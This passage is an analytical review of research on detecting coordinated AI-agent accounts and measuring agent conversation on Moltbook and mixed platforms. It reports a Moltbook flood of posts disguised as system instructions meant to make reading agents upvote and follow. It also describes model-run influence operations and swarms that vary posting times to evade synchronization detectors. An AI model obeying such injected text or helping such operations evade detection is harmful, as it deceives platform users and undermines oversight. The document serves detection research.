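The Coordination Network Toolkit, a program for finding accounts that act together, looks for traces including identical text, similar text, reposts of the same post, links to the same page and replies to the same post. Rewording posts with a language model removes identical text and makes similar text harder to detect, but it doesn't affect the reposts, links or replies.

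| Trace | After a model rewords every post | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical wording | Mostly lost | Quotations, shared templates |
| Similar meaning | Mostly survives | Interest in the same topic |
| Links and hashtags | Survive if the campaign needs them | Popular news |
| Reposts, likes and follows | Survive, as they contain no text | A popular post or person |
| Common targets of replies | Survive | A controversial person |
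| Posting times | Survive unless the operator varies them | Timers, time zones, breaking news |

The traces that are hardest to hide tend to be those the campaign depends on. An operator who wants to promote a website has to link to it, as the fox8 bots did. Those bots also replied to one another unusually often, and better wording would not have hidden that. A campaign that promotes an opinion is harder to find, because its accounts can post the opinion under unrelated posts, with no link or target in common.

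### Coincidences in timing

Suppose two accounts each post 24 times a day at random moments. They form 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of posts, and each pair has a 2 in 86,400 chance of falling within one second. The expected number of coincidences is 576 × 2/86,400, or about 0.013 a day. The chance of five in a day is about 4 in a trillion, so seeing five would be very strong evidence against independence. A researcher would not expect to find even one pair of accounts with five coincidences in a day among 10,000 such accounts, which form about 50 million pairs.

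A single coincidence is not meaningful evidence of coordination at that scale, because the same 10,000 accounts would produce about 670,000 coincidences a day by chance. About 4,400 pairs would coincide at least twice.

Now suppose the two accounts are agents with unrelated operators, and both have timers that fire every hour on the hour. Each agent posts after a short delay because its model needs time to read and write. If this delay varies evenly between 0 and 60 seconds, the agents will post within a second of each other about 0.8 times a day, or five or six times a week. A null model that scatters posts at random predicts 0.09 times a week, so a test based on it would wrongly link almost any two agents with such timers.

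The null model therefore has to keep each account's schedule. Shuffling the timers' starting times suited the earlier example, where timers started at random, but it would fail here because all of these timers start on the hour. A better test compares one account's Monday with the other's Tuesday, and so on for every combination of different days. If the accounts coincide as often on mismatched days as on the same day, their schedules explain the coincidences.

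Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models for timing, and the choice of model changed how detectable most kinds of action appeared. The simplest spreads an action's possible times evenly over the whole period. Another keeps each action's date but redraws its hour from the account's usual hours on that day of the week. A third draws the times from everyone's actions on the same item, which allows for a rush to a viral post. None, as described, keeps the minute of the hour at which each account tends to post, so unrelated agents that post on the hour could still look coordinated.

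A strict null model can also hide real coordination. If one operator runs 50 accounts from a single hourly timer, a null model that preserves each account's schedule will produce the same simultaneous posts, so they will look like chance. Departures from the schedule are more informative. If all 50 accounts miss their 3 p.m. posts on a Tuesday while the rest of the site keeps posting, they probably depend on the same computer, or at least on the same hosting or model company.

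### Two floods on Moltbook

Some coordination is obvious without statistics. *When Agents Talk*, the 10a Labs study, covers 228,684 Moltbook posts by about 39,500 accounts from 28 January to 13 February 2026. Two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 of those posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. Most repeated a slogan offering "Karma for Karma". The other 1,884 contained text disguised as system instructions, meant to make agents that read it give upvotes and follows.

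The matching names and wording suggest a single operator. But the leaked keys still worked that day, so the accounts' registered owner may not have sent the spam.

10a Labs is often cited for its finding that 18.28% of posts were toxic, manipulative or malicious, which concerns content rather than coordination. A language model first sorted all posts into benign and not benign, then assigned the 41,793 that weren't benign to one of three classes:

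| Class | What it covers | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hostility to a group | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | False authority, urgency, fear, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of passwords and keys, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| No class assigned | – | 513 | 0.22% |

Posts that fitted several classes went into the most severe one. Experts checked about 400 posts and revised the model's instructions where it had performed poorly, and a security specialist reviewed the posts flagged as malicious. The experts disagreed with the model most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that this class, which makes up 70% of the harmful posts, may be too broad. The toxic and malicious classes together make up only about 5% of all posts. The study reports no error rates, so nobody can correct the 18.28% figure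 for false positives. The two spam accounts also inflate that figure, which falls to 15.6% without them if the model flagged all their posts.

One small cluster in the study would be hard for a coordination detector to find. It contains about 112 posts with cryptocurrency scam links, each from a different account. An operator with disposable accounts would produce this pattern, but so would many people copying the same scam. Silva and colleagues' filters would exclude any of these accounts that had posted little else.

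The larger flood was in the comments, where four accounts in Li's data (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments, or 32%. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their comments with a usable timestamp were from 5 February. On average, they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters.

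Li argues from the timing of their comments that one person ran all four accounts, using a null model in which comments arrive at random. But EnronEnjoyer must have posted about one comment every two seconds that day, and two unrelated scripts replying to the newest posts that fast would often reach the same post within seconds of each other. A fair null model would keep each account's speed and its preference for new posts.

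The text may be better evidence of a common source. The four accounts' comments were unusually varied, with an average similarity of 0.157 within each account, compared with 0.258 for other accounts. Li took this as evidence against a single operator, or as a sign of deliberately varied prompts. But comments from different accounts in the group were about as similar (0.160) as comments from the same account. Four separate operators would probably have given their accounts at least slightly different habits.

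The 32% is a share of the comments Li collected, and that collection was far from complete. Li estimates that agents posted 3.86 million comments on Moltbook in those two weeks, while Ayan's crawl found 4.4 million on 5 February alone. If the four accounts wrote none of the missing comments, their true share was about 3%.

Their share then fell to 0.5% in Li's data for 5 to 10 February. Li attributes the fall to an intervention by the platform in the abstract, but reports only that the accounts stopped in the rest of the paper, so the cause is uncertain. Li also changed the sampling after 5 February to favour posts with many comments. The four accounts had mostly chosen posts with few upvotes, so the new sample may have missed some of their activity and made the fall look larger than it was.

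### Operations that model companies have caught

Researchers studying Moltbook can read the posts but have to guess at the instructions behind them. Model companies can see those instructions, though they often rely on others to learn what happened to the posts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran over 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with political views. Claude wrote comments in the appropriate language and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of their content went viral, but the operator seems to have wanted lasting engagement rather than a large audience. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-linked campaigns but could not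 confirm a link to any state.

This case matters for detection because the model chose the accounts' actions as well as their words. A script that makes every account like the same post is easy to detect, but a model that decides separately for each persona may have some accounts comment, some share and others do nothing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine newer cases. One involved about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 accounts that commented on their stories. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Despite the rewording, the sites still showed signs of being connected. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within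 three minutes of each other. The agency had also registered the domains within a ten-week period and hosted all the sites through a single deployment, which connected them to one operator.

Another operation, which sold its services in Malaysia, ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. Its software made each account behave normally for a while before using it in a campaign, so a study that covered only that early period would have found nothing.

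OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that had generated posts for a covert campaign against building data centres in the United States.

These operations were real, but they aren't a representative sample because Anthropic selected the most notable cases. Outsiders also can't check the private prompts. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, sometimes because Anthropic banned the operators before they had built an audience. The content reached the most people through state broadcasters, which already had large audiences.

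### The swarm warning and a simulated test

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of operations that would need far less human work. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals with varied content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could make a fringe view look like a consensus, harass critics, or flood the web with text that later models learn from. It could also vary the timing of its posts to evade detectors that look for synchronized activity.

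They say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and what those platforms reward. The 2025 influence service already fits part of the definition, since it used persistent personas on two platforms to pursue shared goals. However, Anthropic describes such systems as only semi-autonomous and doesn't report that this one used the reactions it got to improve itself.

It is less clear whether a swarm would change many minds. Schroeder and colleagues cite Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove some of the limits that human labour placed on these campaigns. Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that producing more content doesn't by itself attract an audience, but these cases can't show what an operation could achieve if nobody stopped it.

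The larger effects come from simulations. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 80 coordinated agents among 200 simulated people, each a language model with a profile based on a Reddit user. The agents argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. Compared with runs without them, opposition to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points and opposition to abortion by 12.5, but opposition to feminism by only 0.5. In a separate test on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no visible effect, but an effect began to appear with 40.

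The 80 agents made up 29% of the participants. An operator could reach that share in a small forum but hardly on a large platform. The participants they persuaded were also language models, which may change their stated views more easily than people do. The results show that the mechanism can work in a simulation, but the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for real voters.

### Common owners, common instructions and agreements between agents

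Suppose six agents criticize the closure of the old bridge on the same morning. Mara may own all six, or six traders may each own one and have copied the same persona file from the market's website. The agents may also have met in a thread and divided the arguments among themselves. Their posts could look the same in all three cases, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell which one happened.

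| Explanation | Evidence for it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | The same paying customer, private server or claiming account | Unrelated customers of one hosting company |
| Common instructions | The same text in the agents' files; copies that behave alike in isolation | The same language model or default settings |
| Coordination that agents reach themselves | A proposal that the agents read, then a change that their instructions don't explain | Operators who give the same order at that moment |

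Several of these explanations can be true at once. The French agency's sites had a common owner and standardised prompts. In another of Anthropic's cases, several people who supported an Iranian opposition group used the same playbook on a shared agent platform, but they shared no account infrastructure and showed no signs of coordination. Looking for a common owner would have missed them. Anthropic found more generally that shared instruction files let people contribute to an operation without knowing one another.

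In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of sharing a goal from the effect of working as a team. They simulated a network in which ten campaign agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents, and ran each of three conditions three times. In the first condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate agent combined these into a shared plan.

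| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Most of the similarity appeared before the agents knew their teammates. When they shared only a goal, their reposts overlapped by 0.17 more than those of ordinary agents, and a joint strategy added 0.07. A detector would probably have flagged them in every condition, and its score would have been weak evidence of whether they had planned together.

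Even in the goal-only condition, the agents could read each other's posts and easily find one another through a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Some of the 0.17 may be due to this contact. A cleaner test would run the same agents separately, with identical instructions, so that they couldn't see each other's posts.

Researchers can't isolate other people's agents on a live platform, but they may find agents that have the same instructions but never read the thread where the plan appeared. If those agents attack the bridge closure in the same way and at the same time as the agents that read the thread, the thread probably wasn't the cause.

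## Measuring conversation on a platform where only agents post

Six agents can criticize a bridge closure in the same Moltbook thread without answering one another. Each may read the post, leave a comment and never return. On an agent-only platform, researchers can measure how often this happens without first determining which accounts are agents, although some accounts still post on a person's instructions.

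Chirper.ai, an agent network from 2023, was the forerunner of Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) puts its population at about 65,000 agents, which ran on preset language models and had no memories of their own. Moltbook's agents can keep notes, so one could in principle recognise another agent it had argued with the day before.

### Six measures of conversation

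| Measure | Definition | Human baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Thread depth | The number of reply steps from a comment up to the post; a direct reply to the post has depth 1 | Threads of similar size on a forum with the same layout |
| Reciprocity | The share of contacts between accounts that go both ways | A reply network built by the same rule from equally complete data |
| Reply delay | Whether a comment gets a reply at all, and how long the first one takes | Comments followed for the same length of time |
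| Repeated contact (re-entry) | The share of a thread's comments whose authors had already commented in it | Threads with as many comments |
| Attention inequality | How unevenly authors share the comments or votes, often given as a Gini coefficient from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one author gets everything) | A forum of similar size and age |
| Change after feedback | Whether an agent's later posts move towards those that earned votes or those it commented on | People's posts before and after votes, plus a shuffled copy of the same data |

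Suppose Mara's agent opens a thread about the bridge on Moltbook. Tomas's agent replies to the post, Mara's agent answers that comment, and Tomas's agent answers back. BridgeCount and a stranger's agent each reply to the post once. The five comments have depths of 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1, so the average comment depth is 1.6 and the thread's maximum depth is 3. Three pairs of accounts have interacted, and in one pair each account has replied to the other, so reciprocity is 33%. If reciprocity is counted by one-way links instead, it is 50%, because two of the four links are returned. Re-entry, as defined in *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026), is 20%, because only one of the five comments, the second by Tomas's agent, comes from an account that had already commented. Writing the post doesn't count as an earlier comment.

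Studies of Moltbook use all of these versions, often under the same name. Re-entry can also mislead when it is the only measure used, since a bot that pastes the same slogan into a thread 20 times scores very high on it.

### How much of the activity is discourse

Token commands make up most of Moltbook's posts, and Ayan found that commands and ordinary posts came largely from different agents. Only 3.7% of agents that posted did both. The commands were concentrated in the February rush, and by March agents were publishing about as many ordinary posts as commands each day.

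Most comments (84% of those Ayan collected) were on ordinary posts, but many of them were spam. Garcia, De Marzo and Marin identified 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. These were only 0.8% of all posts, but they held about 10 million comments, roughly half of the total. The two signs of flooding were that fewer than half of a post's comments were unique and that the post had fewer than one distinct author for every five comments. If either sign was enough to exclude a post, the filter would also have removed long dialogues, because 20 comments between two agents have only one author for every ten comments.

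The remaining comments are usually on topic. Ayan converted posts and comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared them using cosine similarity. The average similarity between a comment and its post was 0.182, compared with 0.117 for random pairs. The difference is small but clear with 50,000 pairs of each kind. Some of the difference may come from the submolt's shared topic, because any comment in a philosophy submolt will resemble any post there. Pairing each comment with a different post from the same submolt would be a stricter test.

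Ayan sorted 815,735 ordinary posts into 300 topics and found that 29% concerned AI, agents and their tools, 11% cryptocurrency, 9% Moltbook itself, and 7% consciousness, identity and memory. More than a third belonged to a long tail of topics that included food, religion and sports. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar themes in 122,438 posts from the first days. The tone was mostly neutral, and warmth was concentrated in greetings and offers of help. By contrast, *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports language about identity in 68% of unique messages. That figure comes from counting key phrases in the first 3.5 days, and one of the most common, "memory", is also an ordinary technical word for an agent. Agents also discussed the token commands in submolts devoted to other subjects. Feng and colleagues found 886 such posts,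 of which 305 were complaints.

### Totals that resemble human data

The October version of Garcia, De Marzo and Marin's study covers the longest period of any study of Moltbook, from 27 January to 6 October 2026. It includes 4,189,979 posts, 19,617,496 comments and 184,909 active agents. Many of its totals follow patterns known from human platforms.

Comments per post on Moltbook have a heavy tail, with most posts getting few comments and a handful getting thousands. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number with x comments falls roughly as x^−α, where α is 2.22. This implies that about one in 17 of these posts gets at least 1,000 comments. On Reddit, α is between 1.7 and 1.9, which would imply between one in eight and one in five. The two distributions have a similar shape, but Moltbook has proportionally fewer very long threads.

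Attention to a post also fades as the post ages. The researchers measured how much a post's comment count grew in half an hour, as a share of the comments it already had. This growth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age (the fitted exponent was −1.23), much as earlier researchers had found on Twitter. Seven groups of posts, one from the middle of each month from February to August, followed nearly the same curve.

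A thread with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power of 0.79. Garcia and the other researchers tested whether downvotes (only 0.31% of all votes), the author's standing, contentious topics or voting that ends early could explain the difference. None did, and the cause is still unknown.

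Holtz had already found that overall activity in Moltbook's first 3.5 days resembled activity on human platforms. The data covered 6,159 agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. A few agents did most of the posting, and agents were on average 2.91 steps apart in the reply network, slightly closer than people on Facebook in the early 2010s.

These patterns can all arise without conversation. If every agent comments once and tends to choose posts that already have many comments, a few posts will collect most of the comments even though no agent has answered another.

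*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies thousands of agents that discovered in June 2026 that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The number of agents that met on a page followed a heavy-tailed distribution. The agents did cooperate, but a model with one adjustable parameter, in which agents copy what they see, reproduced this distribution without memory or lasting relationships.

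The distribution of activity across agents is a poor guide to whether they talk to each other, because it can resemble that of a human forum even when pairs of agents exchange very little. In Holtz's sample, the exponent for activity per agent was 1.70, in the range typical of human forums, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Ayan found almost the same exponent, 1.72, among ordinary posts over 61 days, with even less reciprocity.

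The shape of threads is a harder test because it depends on who replies to whom. In the eight-month data, wide threads are shallow for their size and deep ones are narrow, just as on Reddit. The resemblance disappears when the researchers measure depth and width separately. If threads grew by critical branching, where each comment attracts one reply on average, a thread with four times as many comments would be about twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, such a thread is only 1.15 times as deep but 4.6 times as wide. Threads grow long mainly because more agents reply to the same post.

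Attention on Moltbook is very unequal, but the accounts that receive the most may not keep it for long. Ayan found that the top 1% of authors received 57% of all comments, with a Gini coefficient of 0.934. Li, Li and Zhou ranked accounts by daily attention and found that the leaders kept changing. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The lack of replies is weak evidence about what agents know of one another, since most of the posts may have gone unread.

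### Depth, counted in several ways

Published figures for conversation depth range from 1.03 to 3, mostly because the studies measure depth differently. Holtz reports an average comment depth of 1.07. Eziz reports an average maximum depth of 1.38 for threads with at least one comment. Garcia and colleagues report a median maximum depth of 3, but only for threads with 25 to 99 comments.

Ayan reports an average comment depth of 1.03, but also reports that 6.6% of comments reply to other comments, which alone would put the average at 1.066 or more. Either the average or the breakdown must be slightly wrong.

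Ayan argues that threads look much less shallow without the token posts, but the published numbers show that any such effect must be small. Even if every comment on a token post were a direct reply, at most 7.9% of the comments on ordinary posts could be replies to other comments.

The median maximum depth of 3 could mean that conversation deepened after the launch. Only 13.2% of the threads in that group were completely flat, which is compatible with Ayan's low rate of nested replies. If each comment has a 6.6% chance of being nested, a 25-comment thread will be flat only 18% of the time, and longer threads less often. A maximum depth of 3 is harder to reach by chance. If every comment had a 7% chance of receiving a reply, as in Holtz's data, fewer than one in five 40-comment threads would get that deep. Either replies cluster in a few exchanges or the agents active later in 2026 answer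 one another more often. The average comment depth for each month would help show which explanation is right.

### Reciprocity

The reciprocity figures vary even more:

| Study | Data end | What counts as contact | Mutual pairs | Links with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | A reply to a post or comment | 10.9% | 19.7% |
| Eziz | 4 February | A reply to a post or comment, counted within one thread | 1.0% | 2.0% |
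| Li | 10 February | A comment on the other's post | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Ayan | 29 March | A comment on the other's post | 1.4% | 2.7% |

Each study published one of the last two columns, and the other can be calculated from it. If p is the share of pairs that are mutual, the share of links with a counterpart is 2p/(1 + p). Feng and colleagues report 2.9% for the first month.

Holtz and Ayan count mutual pairs differently, so Ayan's much lower figure doesn't show that agents became less sociable. Holtz counts replies to comments as well as to posts, so if Tomas's agent comments on a post by Mara's agent and Mara's agent replies, the pair is mutual. Ayan counts the pair only if Mara's agent also comments on a post by Tomas's agent. Eziz counts replies to comments, as Holtz does, but treats each thread separately.

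The number of agents also matters when comparing reciprocity. In a network where links form at random, the chance that a link is returned equals the network's density, the share of all possible links that exist. Holtz's network had a density of 0.2%, and its reciprocity was about 100 times the level expected by chance. Li's network had a density of 0.013%, and its reciprocity was about 80 times that expected by chance. By this measure, the two networks are similar, although a better null model would also keep each agent's activity and popularity the same.

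Incomplete crawls lower measured reciprocity further. Li collected about 12% of the site's comments, and 39% of those had no author's name. If the missing comments were a random sample, the real reciprocity could be several times the 1.1% Li measured. Ayan collected 79% of comments, so the same correction would raise Ayan's 2.7% only to about 3.4%.

Li compares Moltbook with human networks where 20% to 30% of links are reciprocated, while Holtz uses a range of 30% to 70%. Neither range is a suitable baseline unless it comes from comments on a forum. People on Reddit may also seldom comment on each other's posts, and any forum would seem to have few reciprocated links compared with a network of friends or followers.

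### Replies within seconds or not at all

Eziz measured whether a comment gets a reply separately from how fast the first reply comes when there is one, because an average delay mixes the two. The sample included 223,316 comments from 28 January to 4 February that could have received replies. For comparison, Eziz made the same calculations for 1,104 threads from nearly the same week on six Reddit forums, mostly about programming and AI.

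| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that received a direct reply | 9.6% | 36.2% |
| Median time to the first reply | 4.55 seconds | 39 minutes |
| Time by which 90% of first replies had arrived | 50 seconds | 9.4 hours |
| Average maximum depth | 1.38 | 2.17 |

On Moltbook, the chance of getting a reply is 9.61%, and a reply that does come has a 98.06% chance of arriving within five minutes. The chance of getting a reply within five minutes is therefore 9.61% × 98.06%, or 9.42%. Making every reply instant would raise this by only 0.2 percentage points, so conversation is limited by a lack of replies rather than by their speed.

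Eziz also matched 813 Moltbook threads with Reddit threads of similar topic, hour and early activity. The matched Moltbook threads were 1.19 levels shallower and ended 8.6 hours sooner. Re-entry differed much less, by four percentage points, and Eziz warns that the direction of this difference can depend on which threads are compared. Only 2.3% of Moltbook threads had a match, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical ones.

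The timing of the replies suggests that many came from scripts. A tenth arrived within 3.67 seconds and half within 4.55 seconds, so 40% had delays that differed by less than a second. Independent agents with different models and threads of different lengths would be unlikely to reply with such similar delays. Eziz's definition also counts an agent's reply to its own comment.

About 97% of the comments that received a reply were in the group of submolts that Eziz labels social or casual, which includes the main submolt, general. In the other groups, between 0.9% and 2.3% of comments received a reply, and the median delay ranged from about half a minute to just under two minutes. The 9.6% figure may therefore overstate how common conversation between agents was.

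In practice, the sample also covers less than a week. It has no comments for almost 42 hours from 31 January, although the same archive contains 38,166 posts from that period. Nearly 99% of the sample's comments come from the two and a half days after the gap. In Holtz's data, which end soon after the gap begins, 6.5% of comments received a reply, so low reply rates, at least, aren't limited to the days after the gap.

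### Testing whether agents adapt

Agents could learn from one another without replying. Li, Li and Zhou tested this using 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments from the platform's launch to 8 February.

To test the effect of votes, they divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. Within a group, they took the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and calculated the average meaning of each set. They then checked whether the agent's next group moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones. Their measure, net progress, is

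NP = Δ_bottom − Δ_top,

where each Δ is the change in the agent's distance from that set. Suppose an agent's distance from its popular posts falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and its distance from its unpopular ones rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Then Δ_top is −0.05, Δ_bottom is +0.04, and net progress is 0.09, a sign of adaptation.

For a null model, the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts in each group and repeated the calculation. This preserved any drift in what the agent wrote about but broke its link with votes. The real results clustered around zero and were almost the same as the shuffled ones. The same was true when the researchers compared wording instead of meaning.

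They tested the effect of contact in a similar way. For each comment, they compared the agent's posts from before and after the comment, for example 20 on each side, with the post it had commented on. They repeated this with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. On average, commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more similar to it.

These are the best-controlled results on the question, but they concern only an agent's general subject matter. For example, Tomas's agent took the figure of 40 stalls from another post and repeated it the next day, but one number would hardly change the average meaning of 20 posts. The contact test also requires many posts within 12 days, so its results apply to the busiest agents, which may be the most rigidly scripted. Agents that never looked up their scores could not have adapted to votes.

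Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their MoltNet dataset, which covers the first month. They found each agent's most upvoted post and compared the agent's posts before and after it. Agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running total of approval, published about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. Among the 9,214 agents with enough text to compare, 71% wrote posts that were less similar to their profile description after that point, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers took this as evidence that rewards make agents post more and drift from their personas.

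But the analysis has no baseline in which each agent's posts are shuffled, and other explanations fit the results. If the most upvoted of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share of posts after it is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 33% for three posts and 45% for ten. The average share fell to about 35% among agents with moderate karma, roughly what chance predicts for an agent with few posts. The busiest agents averaged 60%, which means only that their most popular post tended to come early, perhaps because Moltbook had its largest audience in the first days.

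Agents could also drift from their personas without rewards. Feng and colleagues found that posts became less similar to agents' profiles during their first week regardless of votes, with similarity falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. An agent's first post is often an introduction, which resembles its profile, whereas later token commands don't resemble any agent's profile. The researchers could test whether votes matter by repeating the calculation with a random post from each agent instead of its most upvoted one. Until someone does that, the shuffled test by Li, Li and Zhou is better evidence.

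MoltNet also contains a possible sign of short-term influence. Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. Agents may have picked up the post's tone, but a divisive subject could have made both the post and the comments hostile.

### What Li's half-lives measure

Li reports that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another. In threads that a human-directed account started, the half-life was 0.58 reply levels, and in threads that an autonomous account started, it was 0.72. After d levels, the share that remains is

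0.5^(d/h),

where h is the half-life. After one level, that leaves about 30% in the human-directed threads and 38% in the autonomous ones.

The trait that Li measured was the number of words. These were the averages in 267 threads with at least two levels of replies:

| | Post | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-directed threads | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words |
| Autonomous threads | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words |

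The half-lives don't match these averages. In the human-directed threads, first-level replies averaged 55% of the post's length, not the 30% that the half-life implies. In the autonomous threads, they were no shorter than the post. An exponential curve through the post and the second level would give half-lives of about 0.7 levels for the human-directed threads and 2.4 for the autonomous ones. Text still shrinks faster in the human-directed threads, but Li's figures are unreliable for predicting how much length remains after a reply.

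Li interprets the result as a forgetting mechanism built into AI dialogue, but length can't show that. Comments are usually shorter than posts among people too, so one would expect short replies to a long post on any forum. A short reply can also preserve everything that matters. "The market will lose 40 stalls" passes on Mara's full claim in six words. To measure how influence decays, a researcher would have to follow a claim, an opinion or an unusual phrase from one reply to the next. The labels "human-directed" and "autonomous" also come from Li's timing rule, so some threads are probably in the wrong row.

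### Findings that rest on the first weeks

| Finding | Latest data |
|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed totals, fading attention, and upvotes that lag behind comments | 6 October |
| Threads that widen without getting much deeper | 6 October |
| Low reciprocity and comments that are on topic | 29 March |
| Less resemblance to the profile after the most upvoted post | 28 February |
| Replies that get shorter at each level | 10 February |
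| No adaptation to votes or to posts that agents commented on | 8 February |
| Replies within seconds or not at all | 4 February |

The number of agents active on Moltbook in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day. The agents that remain may have more committed operators or better memory, or they may be scripts that nobody has switched off.

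Some early patterns have already disappeared. At launch, the number of comments per post followed a power law and thread depths had a single peak. Over eight months, a lognormal curve fits the comment counts better, and thread depths have two peaks. The later data are incomplete, because the crawler captured only about 85% of new posts from June onwards. But they are the best reason to think that results from the first fortnight, including the failure to adapt, could change.

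### Why the talk is shallow

Researchers have suggested that agents forget, are inactive between heartbeats (their scheduled check-ins), see the wrong posts in their feeds, or have their own posts crowded out by spam. These explanations make slightly different predictions.

Short context doesn't explain well why most comments never get even one reply. The average thread in Eziz's data had only six comments, which would easily fit into a model's context, and OpenClaw's default heartbeat also includes the earlier conversation. Short context could end a discussion that lasts for days, because agents would lose track of the exchange once it dropped out of the text their model works from.

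Eziz found that 9.42% of comments had a reply after five minutes and 9.82% after an hour. Few received their first reply after that, so agents that woke later rarely went back to answer. Scheduled waking should make replies slower than this. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and answers whatever has arrived would take 15 minutes on average, and one that wakes every four hours would take two hours.

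Eziz also looked for a shared four-hour rhythm in the times of comments. On a scale from 0 (comments spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all at the same point in it), the result was 0.03. This isn't evidence against heartbeats, because agents with four-hour timers would still produce an even spread if their timers started at different moments. Testing for heartbeats would require following individual agents.

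Spam makes threads look shallower, since bots mostly reply directly to posts. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, the ten busiest commenters wrote about 42% of all comments. Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16%. But threads are still shallow without spam. Very long threads, which Ayan describes as mostly short, formulaic replies from a few bots, held 53% of the comments. Even if none of those comments replied to another comment, nested replies would make up at most 14% of the remaining comments, compared with 6.6% of all comments. Garcia and colleagues excluded flooded posts and still found that depth hardly grew with the size of a thread.

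Feed design and operators' instructions seem the most likely main causes. An agent that asks for recent posts receives a list, and the obvious next step is to comment on one of them. Wilson and colleagues told their thirteen agents to find three interesting posts and comment on them, and a thousand agents with those instructions would produce wide, flat threads even if they had perfect memories. Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents happened on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, while mentions accounted for only 0.8%. The 86% would be more informative if Li had reported how many posts in the feed had so few upvotes. Eziz adds that limits imposed by moderators, or agents that send comments in batches, could leave similar traces.

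Data from Moltbook alone can't show why its threads are shallow, because memory, timers, feeds and instructions all vary together from one operator to the next. A researcher could separate their effects by running identical agents on a closed copy of the forum and changing one thing at a time. The most useful first change would be to show each agent the replies to its own comments at every heartbeat. If threads then became deeper, the agents on Moltbook were probably already capable of longer exchanges.

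## Tracing agent encounters on platforms shared with people

Exchanges between agents are much harder to find on mixed platforms than on Moltbook. If agents write 2% of all posts and replies and choose at random which posts to answer, only one reply in 2,500 goes from one agent to another. Real agents don't choose at random, but a researcher collecting an ordinary feed will still have to search through a lot of human conversation to find each exchange.

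Undeclared agents make this harder, because the researcher has to classify both accounts in an encounter correctly. In the earlier base-rate example, where 2% of accounts were agents, about 27% of the accounts the detector flagged were agents. If its mistakes are independent, only about 7% of pairs of flagged accounts would consist of two agents.

People also act as intermediaries between the agents in many threads. The Quint describes an argument on X about schooling in India in which one user tagged Grok to check a claim and another then asked Perplexity, a rival AI service whose X bot is called AskPerplexity. Both models replied only because users asked them to, and neither needed to read the other's answer.

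### Grok in public threads

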